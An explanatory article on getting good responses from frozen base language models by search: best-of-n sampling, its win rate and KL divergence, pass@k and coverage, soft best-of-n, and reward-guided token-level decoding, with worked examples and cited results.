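# Searching an Unaligned Base Language Model for Its Best Responses

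## What does it mean to search a base model's outputs?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, they fit the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to a very large body of text, so that its probabilities match how that text continues. In post-training, they adjust the weights so that the model follows instructions and gives answers people like. A base model has only been through pretraining. It can continue almost any document, but nobody has trained it to be helpful, and a good reply to a question is only one of many continuations it might produce.

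Searching can get good replies from a base model without post-training. The weights stay frozen while a program draws several continuations from the model, or several versions of part of one, scores them and keeps the best. In *Beyond Tokens*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) class such methods as decoding, which they define as any procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text at the time of use, and distinguish them from training. Searching is appealing partly because training a large model is expensive, and partly because it helps researchers study what pretraining contributes. If selection alone gets good answers out of a frozen model, then pretraining must already have made those answers possible, and researchers can ask how much of the apparent effect of post-training was already present.

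### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

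$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x).$$

These products shrink quickly as responses get longer. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. Researchers therefore add the logarithms of the token probabilities rather than multiply the probabilities themselves, and often divide the sum by the number of tokens to compare long texts with short ones.

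To generate text by sampling, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, computes the probabilities for the next token and repeats. Two runs on the same prompt will usually differ. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary by dividing every logit by a number $\tau$ before the program computes the probabilities. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at $\tau = 1$, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At $\tau = 0.5$ they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at $\tau = 2$ roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding.

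Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. Asked who first walked on the Moon, a model might give "The" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and "Neil" 0.4. If the most probable token after "The" has probability 0.3, and "Armstrong" follows "Neil" with probability 0.95, greedy decoding produces a two-token text with probability 0.18, even though "Neil Armstrong" has probability 0.38.

The most probable text is also not necessarily a good one. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch et al., 2024), a survey of generation methods, notes that exact searches for the most probable output of translation models often returned an empty string. It compares this to flipping a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but that is not a typical result. So "the best response" has to mean best by some stated measure, and probability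 is only one possible measure.

### What a base model does with a question

A base model treats a question as the beginning of a document, and many documents that begin with a question do not answer it. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual behaviours: the model repeats the question, adds further questions, supplies surrounding context, or answers in a way that people find incoherent or unhelpful. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model GPT-3 might explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues a pattern as though the request were "text on a random webpage".

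Whether a base model answers a question, and how well, depends heavily on the model and on the wording around the question. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and had another model sort the outputs into answers and mere continuations. Given only the question, the Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and the researchers called it "a nearly pure base model"; it answered more often when they presented the question as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant. The same conversational format lowered one Qwen2.5 mathematics model's average score over five mathematics benchmarks from 38.2% to 0.0%. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining text included questions joined to their answers. Base models differ enough that a result from one family may not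 carry over to another.

Post-training normally removes this uncertainty. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how the company turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Hired labelers wrote examples of good responses, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. Labelers then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to adjust the language model's weights to favor outputs that the second network scored highly. Labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI thought the process mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. OpenAI inferred this from the small amount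 of training and did not measure it directly, but the argument shows why people thought a base model contained something worth searching for.

OpenAI also described GPT-3 as not aligned with its users. Papers on search use "unaligned" in the same sense, to describe a base model that nobody has trained on human preferences. The word does not mean that the model is hostile or pursues some aim of its own. An unaligned model may write cruel or kind text, depending on what is likely to come next.

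### The parts of a search

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives a general form for the problem. A program can draw responses from a frozen model but has no access to the true measure of their quality, only an imperfect estimate. Every search needs a proposer (here the base model), a scorer that rates the proposer's outputs, and a rule for selecting among them based on the scores. The simplest complete search is best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ full responses and returns the one with the highest score. Some methods also score unfinished text, and some of those can rewind, which means deleting part of the generated text and regenerating it.

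Take Leike's prompt, a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, and suppose that three samples come back:

- A: "Explain gravity to a six-year-old. Explain the Big Bang to a six-year-old."
- B: "Astronauts flew to the Moon in the Space Shuttle, walked about and planted a flag."
- C: "Three astronauts went to the Moon in a rocket. Two of them walked on it and picked up some rocks, and then they all came home."

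A is a reasonable guess at a page of writing exercises. B looks like an answer but is wrong, since the Shuttle never went to the Moon. C is what the user wanted. Three different scorers might rate them as follows (the numbers are as invented as the answers):

| Candidate | Average log-probability per token | Model's own verdict: chance that this is a good answer | Outside reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
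| A | −0.9 | 0.10 | −2.1 |
| B | −1.3 | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| C | −1.6 | 0.75 | 1.2 |

Each column gives a different winner, even though the proposer, samples and rule (take the highest score) are the same. A search with rewinding could have scored B before it was finished, at "in the Space Shuttle", then deleted those words and drawn a new continuation from "flew to the Moon".

A scorer could pick C only because C was among the samples. A base model's coverage is the probability it gives to good responses. The lower the coverage, the more samples a search typically needs to find a good response.

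### Where the score comes from

The outside reward model in the last column is a separate network trained to predict which responses people prefer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built theirs by showing people pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and recording which one they chose. They took a language model, added a layer that outputs a single number $r$, and trained it to minimise

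$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of zero between two scores thus predicts an even split among human judges, and a gap of 2 predicts that 88% will side with the higher one. On news summaries, which it had not seen in training, their larger reward model agreed with human labelers 66.5% of the time. That sounds poor until one learns that the labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. It also had a taste for length: where people had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the better version higher in 62.6% of cases, against 76.4% for human judges.

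An outside scorer can also be a checker, such as a set of tests that a computer program must pass. Either way, the knowledge of which response is better comes from outside the base model. A successful search of this kind shows that the base model can produce the good response, but not whether it could have told that response from the bad ones.

In self-evaluation, the base model scores the candidates. The search program puts a candidate into a new prompt with a question about it, and uses the model's reply as the score. *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023), for example, asks the model whether the assistant's response is harmful or harmless. A success here is stronger evidence about the base model, because the model's own frozen weights distinguish good responses from bad ones. But a person, rather than the model, chose to look for harmlessness.

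The remaining source is the probability the model gives to the text, without asking it a question. This method relies least on outside help, because the only standard of quality supplied is the assumption that likelier text is better. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) compared it with a checker on 164 programming problems. One sample per problem from their model Codex-S was correct 37.7% of the time. Drawing 100 samples and keeping the one with the highest average log-probability per token raised this to 44.5%, while keeping one that passed the tests raised it to 77.5%. The model's own probabilities, at least when used this simply, therefore missed most of the possible improvement. For a related model, choosing by total log-probability instead of the average could do slightly worse than choosing at random. Codex-S had extra training on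 correct code, so it is not strictly a base model, but the gap between the two scorers is still informative. Matters of taste seem harder still. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from models already trained on human feedback, log-probability agreed with people no more often than chance.

### Two measurements: pass@k and KL divergence

The figure of 77.5% is an example of pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Here $k$ is 100; pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. To estimate it without too much noise, Chen and colleagues draw a larger number $n$ of samples for each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random handful of $k$ contains at least one of them:

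$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over problems. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and $k = 3$, this gives $1 - 56/120$, or about 53%.

Pass@k differs from the accuracy of best-of-n sampling because it assumes a scorer that always picks a correct answer if there is one. Best-of-n must return a single answer, so it fails whenever its scorer picks a wrong one. For this reason, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use pass@k to probe which problems a model can solve at all, not to measure its practical use. They note two ways it can overstate a model's ability. In mathematics, a sample may reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. And with an astronomically large $k$, even tokens drawn uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution, so pass@k is meaningful only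 at values of $k$ that are feasible to sample.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Let $q$ be the distribution of responses the base model gives when sampled normally, and $p$ the distribution of responses that come out of a search. Then

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the search favours responses the base model would rarely give. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. If a search only discarded the worse-scoring half of the base model's output, every remaining response would become twice as likely, and the divergence would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats. Keeping only the top hundredth would give a divergence of about 4.6 nats. The measure is not symmetric, so the order of $p$ and $q$ matters. It puts search and training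 on one scale because both change the distribution of responses the user receives, even though search leaves the weights unchanged.

### From reranking to self-alignment

Researchers were generating lists of candidates and reordering them with a second scoring function before large language models existed. Welleck and colleagues trace the method to work on parsing and speech recognition, citing papers from 2000 onwards. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summaries, using a reward model trained on human comparisons. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to long answers that a version of GPT-3 wrote after browsing the web. They sampled up to 64 answers per question and kept the one their reward model ranked highest. People preferred the selected answers to the same model's unselected answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers produced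 by reinforcement learning against the same reward model. In both projects, the model that generated candidates had learned from human-written examples before the search began, and the model that scored them had learned from human judgments. In 2023 Li and colleagues did without both kinds of training. They claimed that a frozen model with only pretraining could align itself by rating its own unfinished text and rewinding when the rating was bad, and that this capacity was "entirely self-contained".

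## How does best-of-n sampling work, and what does each extra sample buy?

Best-of-n sampling, which Nakano and colleagues used to choose among up to 64 answers, has three steps:

1. Draw $n$ responses to the same prompt, independently, from the model.
2. Score each one.
3. Return the response with the highest score and discard the rest.

The sampling temperature has to be above zero, because greedy decoding would give the same response $n$ times. For every response the user reads, the program generates and scores $n$ candidates, although it can do this in parallel because no candidate depends on another.

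### How often the chosen response wins

Suppose that scores are continuous, so that no two responses tie, and compare the chosen response with one fresh sample from the base model. The $n$ candidates and the fresh sample are $n+1$ independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have the top score. The chosen response loses only if the fresh sample is the top one, which happens with probability $1/(n+1)$. It therefore wins with probability

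$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) call this quantity the win rate. They count a tie as half a win and prove that when ties are possible, the win rate is lower than $n/(n+1)$. If a model had just two equally likely responses, one better than the other, the win rate could never pass 75%, because half of the fresh samples would also be the better response and would at least tie.

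The benefit of each extra sample shrinks quickly. The $n$th sample adds $1/(n(n+1))$ to the win rate, so the second adds about 17 percentage points, the tenth adds less than one point, and the 64th adds about 0.02 points. The expected best score also grows slowly. If scores follow a bell curve, it is at most $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations above the mean. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical result to bound what any selection method can achieve.

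This win rate measures how often the selected text gets the higher score, and its derivation doesn't assume that the scorer is good. A scorer that gave each text an arbitrary number would also produce a 98.5% win rate at $n = 64$. Human judges preferred Nakano and colleagues' selected answers only 68% of the time.

### How far selection moves the output

Selection also changes what kind of text the user receives, and KL divergence measures by how much. For any response, let $u$ be the fraction of the base model's output that scores no higher. For an ordinary sample, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The largest of $n$ such values is below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so its density is $n u^{n-1}$, and the divergence between the two distributions of $u$ is

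$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The table gives this expression alongside the win rate, and adds the expected top score for bell-curve scores.

| $n$ | Win rate, no ties | $\log n - (n-1)/n$, in nats | Expected top score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.34 |
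| 500 | 99.8% | 5.22 | 3.04 |

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the base model, although Stiennon and colleagues and several later papers treated it as exact. In the proof, all possible responses lie along a line from 0 to 1 in order of score, and each occupies a segment as long as its probability. Sampling from the base model means picking a random point and returning the response whose segment contains it. Best-of-n picks $n$ points and returns the response under the rightmost one. The formula measures how far the distribution of the rightmost point diverges from that of a single random point, but every point in a segment gives the same response. Changes in the distribution within a segment therefore count in the formula without affecting the output, so the true divergence can be smaller than the formula's value but never larger.

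How much smaller depends on the lengths of the segments. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 at $n = 64$ and keeps growing. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For responses as improbable as the 100-token example earlier, about $8 \times 10^{-31}$ each, that bound is roughly $4 \times 10^{-25}$ nats at $n = 500$, so the formula is almost exact. The formula can be loose for short answers, as Beirami and colleagues found for a Gemma chat model by about $n = 20$ on the prompt "What is the capital of France?" It is also loose for a checker that only passes or fails responses, because all passing responses get the same score. If a share $p$ of the base model's responses pass, the divergence cannot exceed $\log(1/p)$ however many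 samples the program draws.

The correction makes best-of-n look better. Researchers compare alignment methods by how much they gain for a given KL divergence, reasoning that a model that has moved less from its starting point has probably kept more of its other abilities. Those who treated the formula as exact overstated best-of-n's divergence. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) still treats it as exact when converting 405 samples into a divergence of 5 nats.

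A program could instead keep drawing complete responses until one passes a fixed threshold, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If a share $w$ of base responses pass, this takes $1/w$ draws on average, wins $1 - w/2$ of comparisons and moves the output by $\log(1/w)$ nats. To match the 80% win rate of best-of-4, the threshold must admit the top 40% of responses. That takes 2.5 draws on average instead of four but moves the output by 0.92 nats instead of 0.64, so the threshold saves computation while best-of-n stays closer to the base model.

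### How many samples it takes to find a good response

A high score relative to other samples is little use if all the samples are bad. Suppose that the base model gives a good response with probability $p$. One sample misses with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent samples all miss with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of drawing at least one good response is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each sample has probability $p$ of being good, a 95% chance of getting at least one good response requires roughly $3/p$ samples. That is about 30 samples at $p = 10\%$, 300 at $p = 1\%$, and 3,000 at $p = 0.1\%$. In a comparison with RAIN, Li and colleagues allowed ordinary sampling 500 samples, which would give a 39% chance at $p = 0.1\%$.

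The same arithmetic limits what a failed search can prove. If 10,000 samples contain no success, $p$ is probably below 0.03%, but it need not be zero. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) cautions that successes absent from its own measurements may be rare rather than impossible.

On a benchmark, $p$ varies from problem to problem, so the overall gain is more gradual than the formula suggests. Thirty samples will usually solve a problem with $p = 10\%$, but a problem with $p = 0.01\%$ needs about 30,000 for the same chance of success. As $n$ grows, the search solves harder problems, and each further gain tends to require multiplying the number of samples rather than adding a fixed number.

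Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn this into a theorem about pretraining. They take a distribution $\pi$ of responses worth imitating and a base model $\hat\pi$, and define the coverage profile as

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

the share of $\pi$'s responses that the base model makes at least $N$ times too rare. On a task with right and wrong answers, best-of-n with on the order of $N$ samples falls short of $\pi$ by this share, up to a constant factor. Drawing $N$ samples can thus make up for responses that are up to about $N$ times too rare, but not for those that are much rarer. They also trained small models on a graph-reasoning task and tracked both measures. The KL divergence between the training data and the model improved throughout, while coverage sometimes got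 worse. A base model that predicts text better is therefore not always a better one to search.

### Why finding is not recognising

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is good, but it does not make the scorer better at picking out a good one. Suppose again that $p = 0.1\%$, and that a checker passes every good response and 1% of bad ones. Among 3,000 samples, about three good responses and 30 bad ones will pass. A program that returns any passing response will be right about 9% of the time. Drawing 3 million samples would not improve that figure, because the numbers of good and bad responses that pass grow in proportion.

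Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured the gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it. They tested a chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The figures are now dated, but they cover an unusually wide range of sample sizes. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. The researchers also tried selecting an answer with a reward model, by majority vote, and by a vote weighted with reward-model scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote cannot pick a correct answer that appears only three times in 10,000 samples, and the reward model failed to pick out such answers, although in principle it could have.

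Recent experiments with far fewer samples also find the gap. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B, before further training, answered 38.2% of a set of 500 MATH problems correctly with one sample. Sixteen samples included a correct answer for 76.3% of the problems, but a majority vote among them was right for only 49.3%. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared ways of selecting from the same samples. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights answered each grade-school word problem in the GSM8K benchmark eight times. When asked to pick the best of its eight answers, the model chose a correct one 71.3% of the time, while the most common answer was correct 79.3% of the time. Larger models lost less by judging their own answers, mostly because their choices agreed more often with the majority.

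A scorer can identify the best response if it ranks responses correctly, even when its scores are inaccurate. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, although it can be worse for reinforcement learning than a less accurate model. No real scorer ranks everything correctly, and theorists disagree about which errors matter. Huang and colleagues measured a scorer's error as the average squared difference between its scores and true quality, and found that best-of-n falls short of the best possible method. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object that multiplying every score by ten changes this error without changing which response wins. They instead measure how often the scorer misorders two typical base-model responses.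 If it rarely does, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal for win rate. Their measure seems to suit reward models better, since these models learn only from comparisons. In both analyses, though, too large an $n$ can make the result worse.

### Measurements on base models

The cleanest recent measurements on base models report pass@k, with an answer key as the scorer. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, sampled from Pythia, a family of base models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem at temperature 1, on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, and fitted the results to

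$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) = E_0 + \frac{C_0}{C^{\alpha}},$$

where $C$ is the computation spent on pretraining and the other symbols are constants fitted separately for each $k$. $E_0$ is the part of the failure that no further pretraining would remove. For a single attempt at GSM8K it was about 2, which implies a ceiling of about 14% correct. By 100 attempts it had fallen to roughly zero. The exponent $\alpha$ rose from 0.12 at one attempt to 0.375 at 10,000, so extra pretraining paid off faster when the model had more tries. The 14% ceiling describes Pythia's particular pretraining, and newer models have long passed it. But the interaction between pretraining and sampling also appears in code. On the 164 programming problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that pass@k improved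 more steeply with $k$ in models with more pretraining.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares a base model with three versions of it trained by reinforcement learning, using the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. With few samples, all three trained versions did better than the base model. With 32 samples per problem, the base model found a correct answer to 11 problems, and the trained versions did so for 11, nine and eight. The base model's lead of two or three problems over two of the trained versions could easily be luck, but the trained versions no longer had an advantage.

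Brown and colleagues' 2024 results remain the most dramatic for weak base models. On MATH, Pythia-160M went from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1%. The CodeContests result is probably more meaningful, because a program that passes a set of tests is much harder to produce by guessing than a correct MATH answer. A model that guesses the right number once in a thousand tries will almost certainly do so within 10,000. Brown and colleagues found sound reasoning in over 90% of the 105 correct solutions they read, but those came from the much stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from easier problems. Every Pythia model scored zero on CodeContests even with 10,000 samples, which the researchers attributed to a lack of code in Pythia's pretraining text.

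Results with learned reward models, which are closer to how people use best-of-n, tend to come from models that have already had post-training. In *Language Ranker*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) drew ten candidates per problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first candidate was correct on 25.1% of their MATH problems, and the one chosen by a reward model of similar size on 45.1%. For the stronger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, accuracy rose only from 75.9% to 80.7%. They also trained a scorer with about 0.3 million weights that used the Llama model's internal activity as it finished each answer, and the candidates this scorer chose were correct on 46.3% of the problems. The Llama model's activity therefore contained useful information about which answers were right, though the scorer needed labelled examples to extract it. It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a base model, because its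 candidates may include texts that are not answers.

### Choosing less strictly

Best-of-n treats a lead of 0.01 points exactly like a lead of 10. *Soft best-of-n*, introduced in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), keeps the first two steps but picks the winner at random, with weights that favour high scores. Candidate $i$, with score $r_i$, wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_i/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{r_j/\lambda}}.$$

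$\lambda$ acts as a temperature. Near zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. At very large values, it picks each candidate with equal probability, which is the same as sampling from the base model. With $\lambda = 1$ and the outside reward model's scores from the Moon-landing example, it would pick the writing exercises 2% of the time, the Space Shuttle answer 30% and the correct answer 67%. With $\lambda = 0.25$, it would pick the correct answer 96% of the time.

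Soft best-of-n uses these weights because, for any limit on KL divergence, the distribution with the highest expected score is the base distribution with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\lambda}$, for some $\lambda$, and then rescaled. Soft best-of-n approaches that distribution as $n$ grows, and the remaining divergence shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. For scores between 0 and 1, this divergence is at most $\sinh^2(1/2\lambda)/n$. At $\lambda = 0.25$, 64 samples guarantee a divergence of no more than about 0.2 nats. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the same guarantee would take more than 26,000 samples, because a stronger preference for high scores depends on rarer responses.

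Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, found that softness also reduces the harm from optimizing for a flawed score, especially when the reward model is poor. But a very soft choice makes little use of what the scorer gets right. In a simplified mathematical model of selection among 50 candidates, *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds the lowest error at an intermediate $\lambda$.

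### Whole responses and pieces

Both versions of best-of-n accept or reject a response as a whole, which becomes very inefficient as responses get longer. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses a simple case in which a response consists of $m$ independent pieces and its score is the mean of their scores. Nearly all long responses then score close to the average, because their good and bad pieces cancel out. To beat the average by a fixed amount $\epsilon$, a search over whole responses needs exponentially more samples as $m$ grows, roughly $e^{cm\epsilon^2}$ for some constant $c > 0$. If the search instead chooses the best candidate for each piece before moving on, the number of candidates it needs per piece does not depend on $m$.

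Suppose each piece of a response has a one-half chance of being good, and we want three quarters of the pieces to be good. If we generate two candidates for each piece and keep the better one, we reach that target on average, since both candidates are bad only a quarter of the time. A 20-piece response then requires generating 40 pieces. Searching over whole responses requires nearly 1,000 pieces, because only about one response in 48 reaches the target by chance. For a 100-piece response, the piecewise search generates 200 pieces, while only about one whole response in 3.5 million reaches the target.

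Piecewise selection is harder with real text because each sentence depends on the ones before it, and the quality of an answer is rarely the average of its parts. One wrong step can ruin a proof, for example. Piecewise selection also requires running the scorer on every piece and getting useful ratings for unfinished text. "Astronauts flew to the Moon in" could still become either the correct answer or the one with the Space Shuttle.

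## How can a reward model steer a response before it is finished?

Guided decoding scores unfinished text and uses the scores to decide how generation continues. Reward models learn from comparisons of finished responses, so it is hard to get a usable score for an unfinished one. Most guided decoding methods target the same distribution of finished responses, at least approximately.

### The target distribution

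Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the base model gives response $y$ to some prompt, $r(y)$ the reward model's score, and $\pi(y)$ the probability of $y$ after steering. The aim is a high average score without moving too far from the base model:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p).$$

The constant $\beta$ is the price, in units of reward, of each nat of divergence. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) gives the solution, which is the distribution that soft best-of-n approaches, with $\beta$ in place of $\lambda$:

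$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

We can show that this is the best choice by taking logarithms and rearranging to get $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{p(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. The reinforcement learning used in post-training usually has the same objective, but it changes the model's weights.

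Suppose the base model only ever gives the three Moon-landing responses. A, the writing exercises, has probability 0.90 and score −2.1. B, the Space Shuttle answer, has probability 0.08 and score 0.4. C, the correct answer, has probability 0.02 and score 1.2. At $\beta = 1$ their weights are $0.90\,e^{-2.1} = 0.110$, $0.08\,e^{0.4} = 0.119$ and $0.02\,e^{1.2} = 0.066$. Dividing each weight by the total gives the second row of this table.

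| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Average score | KL from base, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90% | 8% | 2% | −1.83 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 40% | 22% | −0.35 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 43% | 54% | 0.75 | 2.38 |
| 0.25 | under 0.1% | 14% | 86% | 1.09 | 3.31 |

At $\beta = 0.5$, the steered distribution has a total of $0.75 - 0.5 \times 2.38$, or −0.44. Always answering C would get the top score of 1.2, but subtracting $0.5 \times 3.91$ nats would lower the total to −0.76. Under the formula, steering also cannot produce a response that the base model never gives, because its probability stays at zero however high its score.

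### Rating a prefix by what may follow it

With real text, $Z$ is a sum over every possible response, so no program can compute $\pi^*$ and draw from it directly. Exact steering therefore requires the right probability for each next token, which is

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid \text{prefix}) = p(y_t \mid \text{prefix}) \; \exp\!\left(\frac{V(\text{prefix}, y_t) - V(\text{prefix})}{\beta}\right),$$

where $V$ is a value function, a rating of unfinished text according to the rewards it may lead to. The simplest value function is the expected reward if the base model writes the rest. The exact formula needs a slightly different average, which *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) sets out among its standard identities:

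$$V(\text{prefix}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid \text{prefix}\right].$$

This "soft" value gives extra weight to the best continuations, so it can rank tokens differently from expected reward. For example, suppose that $\beta = 0.25$ and that after "Astronauts flew to the Moon in" the base model produces the Space Shuttle answer (reward 0.4) nine times in ten and a correct answer about a rocket (reward 1.2) once in ten. Another opening always leads to a vague answer with reward 0.6. The vague opening has the higher expected reward, 0.60 against 0.48, but the astronaut opening has the higher soft value, 0.70 against 0.60. This is because soft value accounts for steering at the next word, which can favour the rocket, while expected reward assumes that the base model finishes the text without help.

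Either average covers every possible continuation of the text, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that the exact next-token distribution is infeasible to compute, so practical methods approximate it.

### Adding a reward to every token

The simplest approximation is to treat the unfinished text as if it were a complete response. In *ARGS* (2024), Khanov, Burapacheep and Li take the $k$ tokens that the language model considers most likely, append each one to the text so far, and run the reward model on each result. They then rate each token $v$ by

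$$\log p(v \mid \text{prefix}) + w\, r(\text{prefix}, v),$$

and either pick the highest-rated token or sample in proportion to the exponentiated ratings. A larger weight $w$ makes the reward model count for more. This requires $k$ reward-model evaluations per token, though the reward model can be small: with ten candidates, a steered OPT model with 2.7 billion weights took about 1.9 times as long as it did with greedy decoding.

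Khanov and colleagues got most of their results from a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters that they had first trained on responses people preferred. They also tested the original LLaMA, a base model. Steering with ARGS raised the base model's average reward from 3.98 to 5.03, while the further-trained model scored 5.73 with greedy decoding and 6.87 with steering. Steering the base model thus achieved about 60% of the reward gain from the extra training, as measured by the same reward model that did the steering. GPT-4 judged text only from the further-trained model, and rated steered text at least as good as greedy text in 64% of comparisons. Average reward rose with $w$ up to a point and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large $w$ favours short-term reward over coherence. One of their sample answers, which recommends leather gloves for winter, begins seven consecutive sentences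 with "They are also".

### Why fragments are hard to score

A reward model's training loss depends only on the scores of finished responses. Rashid and colleagues prove that a model can minimise this loss while giving any scores to fragments. In their extreme example, the model gives zero to every unfinished text and the full score once the last token arrives, so steering with it would change nothing until the final token. A trained network is unlikely to be this extreme, but it has not been trained to judge fragments such as "Astronauts flew to the Moon in".

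The problem shows up in true base models. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ARGS on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B and scored the finished texts with a separate reward model. The average score improved from −6.47 to −3.51 on harmful requests but dropped from 1.81 to −9.57 on ordinary instructions.

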